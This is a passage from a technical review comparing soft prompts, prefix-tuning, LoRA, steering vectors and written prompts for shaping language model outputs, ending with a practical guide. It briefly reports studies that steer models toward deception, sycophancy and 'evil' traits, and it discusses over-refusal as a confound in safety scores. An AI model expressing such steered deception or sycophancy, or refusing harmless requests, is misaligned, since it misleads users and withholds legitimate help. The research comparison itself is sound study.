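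A safety score alone therefore can't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses nearly everything. Alfarra and colleagues found that soft prompts beat LoRA and steering vectors on safety, but they report no helpfulness scores for those two methods, so the trade-off between safety and helpfulness is still unknown.

### Why the two studies rank the methods differently

| | *PrefixMemory-Tuning* | Alfarra and colleagues |
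|---|---|---|
| Trained vectors | Prefix, 32 positions in every layer | Soft prompt, 100 vectors |
| Task | Give the correct label | Answer or refuse |
| Training examples | 6 to 28 | 10,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | Seven values, 0.0006 to 0.003 |
| LoRA rank | 64 | 2 or 3 |
| Model size (billions of weights) | 3 and 7 | 1 and 3 |

Model size explains little of the difference, because both studies include a model with 3 billion weights. The task probably matters more. An instruction-tuned model can already refuse, so the vectors only have to control when it does, and trained vectors are best at selecting existing behaviours. Choosing among 28 emotion labels based on 28 comments requires finer distinctions. The measures also differ, since a model that stops following the input properly becomes less accurate but may get a higher safety score.

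The parameter budget favoured a different method in each study. In the LLaMA2 tests, LoRA had four times as many trained parameters as the prefix, while Alfarra and colleagues cut LoRA's rank until it had as many parameters as the soft prompt. Matching the two is fair if storage is the constraint, but a developer with a few spare megabytes would not use an adapter that small. In the label tests, LoRA did about as well with rank 8 as with rank 32, but it is unknown whether it would do as well with rank 2.

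Training settings may be the largest factor. The learning rates in the safety study were 30 to 150 times higher than the one in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, and a low rate leaves vectors close to their starting values. Poor starting values can make a model's answers worse. When Alfarra and colleagues put untrained vectors in front of the smallest Llama model, only 49.8% of its answers were safe, against 71% without them. Lu and colleagues' 32-position prefix, which started from real tokens, raised Llama 3-8B's accuracy on reasoning puzzles by 12 points. Prefix-tuning can therefore work in a modern model, at least with good starting values.

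The safety study's results also fit poorly with the attention argument. IFEval's instructions are usually shorter than 100 tokens, so 100 vectors in front of them should swamp the text. The score fell by five points, which is a real loss but much smaller than the collapse in the LLaMA2 tests. Rerunning the LLaMA2 tests with a well-initialised prefix and a search over learning rates would show how much of the problem comes from the attention formula.

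Recent successful work on soft prompts has also trained the vectors to imitate another version of the same model. Alfarra and colleagues used the model with a guard, the steering-token paper used the model with a written instruction, and the study of specialist models by Zhang and colleagues used the model after further training. Text from such a source is already fairly likely under the frozen model, so the vectors need to change the model's output less. For cheerful text, the equivalent is to write a good prompt, collect the model's own answers to it on many subjects, and train the vectors on those answers.

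### Written prompts against the alternatives

The steering-token paper has the closest comparison between a trained vector and a written prompt. The table shows what percentage of the time two of the paper's models obeyed a single request, such as answering in French.

| Model | Written instruction | Trained embedding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.4 | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7 | 92.0 | 91.5 |

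The embedding was less than a point better than a one-sentence written prompt. Using both helped Llama but not Qwen. These behaviours are easy to describe, which gives written instructions an advantage they might not have with a subtle house style.

AxBench covers a much wider range of attributes. Wu and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models to work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary requests. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any of them pulls it down. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a single 0 gives 0.

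In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) later evaluated their own method on the same tests. The table shows scores for steering at layer 20, except in the last row, which shows scores for steering in all layers.

| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoRA, improved training objective | 0.793 | 0.631 |
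| Steering vector from averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's steering | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The written prompt gained most from the larger model, which suggests that its lead over LoRA will persist in stronger ones. Simple steering vectors did badly on both models. But a new training objective raised LoRA's score by 0.15 on the smaller model, so the ranking depends partly on how much effort each method has received. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make a similar case in *Steering LLMs?* for sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features. These did poorly in AxBench but came close to LoRA's score once Jørgensen and Hansen chose the features with labelled data.

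Heyman and Vandeputte improved activation steering by studying how a written prompt changes a model's activations. For each token, they subtracted the activation without the prompt from the activation with it. The prompt strongly changed the activations of some tokens, often at the ends of sentences or where the answer was still undecided, and barely changed the rest. An ordinary steering vector is applied equally to every token. Their method instead computes the steering strength from each token's activation, and is trained to match the activations produced by the prompt.

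One test compared activation steering with prompting on three character traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up) in three models. At the steering strength where the text was as coherent as under a prompt, steering produced slightly stronger expression of the traits than prompting in two models and scored 12 points higher in Qwen2.5-7B (83.9 against 71.6). Models learn to resist these traits in training, which may make prompts less effective than they would be for a trait like cheerfulness.

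For instructions about format, written prompts still worked better than steering in most cases, and combining the two worked better still. On Mistral-7B, the prompt alone succeeded 61.8% of the time, a single-layer version of the steering 62.7%, and the two together 85.5%, though coherence fell by six points. Like a soft prompt, this kind of steering needs gradients, so it loses the main advantage of the simple method, which doesn't need them.

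The type of attribute matters as much as the method. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared prompts with simple steering vectors on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Written prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
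| Character types, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Cheerfulness is closest to a personality trait, a category where steering did well. But steered answers averaged only 44.0 for relevance, against about 80 for prompted answers, and 49.3 for coherence, against about 88. The model often talked about the trait instead of answering the question, much as GPT-2 wrote about films instead of the Medicaid patients. These averages cover all trials, so if they include the strongest settings, gentler steering would reduce relevance and coherence less. Bas and Novak also list fine-tuning among their methods but give no scores for it.

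None of these three comparisons includes a soft prompt or a prefix, so the best evidence on prompts and steering vectors doesn't show where trained vectors would rank for attributes such as tone. Besides the suppression of the text, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* explains such omissions by noting that changing the output of attention generally works less well than changing the activations that pass from layer to layer. It also cites the custom of earlier steering papers.

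### Practical limits of trained vectors

Trained vectors work only with the model they were trained for. A soft prompt for GPT-2 large has 1,280 entries per vector, so it does not fit GPT-2 medium, which expects 1,024. Even models of the same width can't share vectors, because the same numbers represent different things in each. A written prompt usually works on a new model after some rewording, but vectors must be retrained. Developers should therefore keep the training texts, script and tests together for use with the next model.

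People can't read trained vectors as they can a written prompt, where an editor can spot a bad clause and delete it. Faults in the vectors show up only in the output, and the only way to fix them is more training. In the steering-token paper, the nearest word to the French token was "French", and the length tokens were closest to the right numbers. But each token started as the average of its instruction's words, so these matches may reflect little more than the starting point. Anyone who uses someone else's vectors should test them as thoroughly as a fine-tuned model from an unknown source.

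Most users of closed models cannot train vectors because they have no access to gradients. Bas and Novak could prompt both GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, but they could steer only Llama. Many developers therefore have to choose between a strong closed model with a prompt and a weaker open model with trained vectors, and a comparison on the open model alone does not show which would work better.

### A guide by situation

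The written prompt is the baseline for every row below. Anything a developer trains is worth testing both with the prompt and in place of it, since the combination often performed best.

| Situation | Start with | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, text access only | A written prompt, with redrafting until a classifier accepts the text | Whether the provider offers fine-tuning, if the prompt falls short |
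| Open model that already obeys the instruction | The written prompt | Whether the instruction still holds late in long texts |
| The attribute depends on facts, such as imitating a public figure | A written prompt that supplies the facts | Accuracy as well as style |
| A long prompt that runs on every request | A soft prompt trained to imitate the model's answers under that prompt | Subjects absent from the training texts |
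| Many attributes or users on one shared open model | One soft prompt each | A small LoRA adapter on the same data, if the server can batch adapters |
| The model fails at the attribute even with examples in the prompt | A LoRA adapter | Whether other skills got worse |
| A quick experiment, or a need to vary the strength | A steering vector from averages, with 100 or more contrasting examples | Relevance and coherence at each strength |
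| A phone or other small device with no room for a guard model | A soft prompt distilled from the model and guard | Refusals of harmless requests, and a second judge from another developer |
| A small base model that does not follow instructions | A prefix, with contrastive training or a discriminator if plain training brings in unwanted subject matter | Film words or their equivalent in the output |
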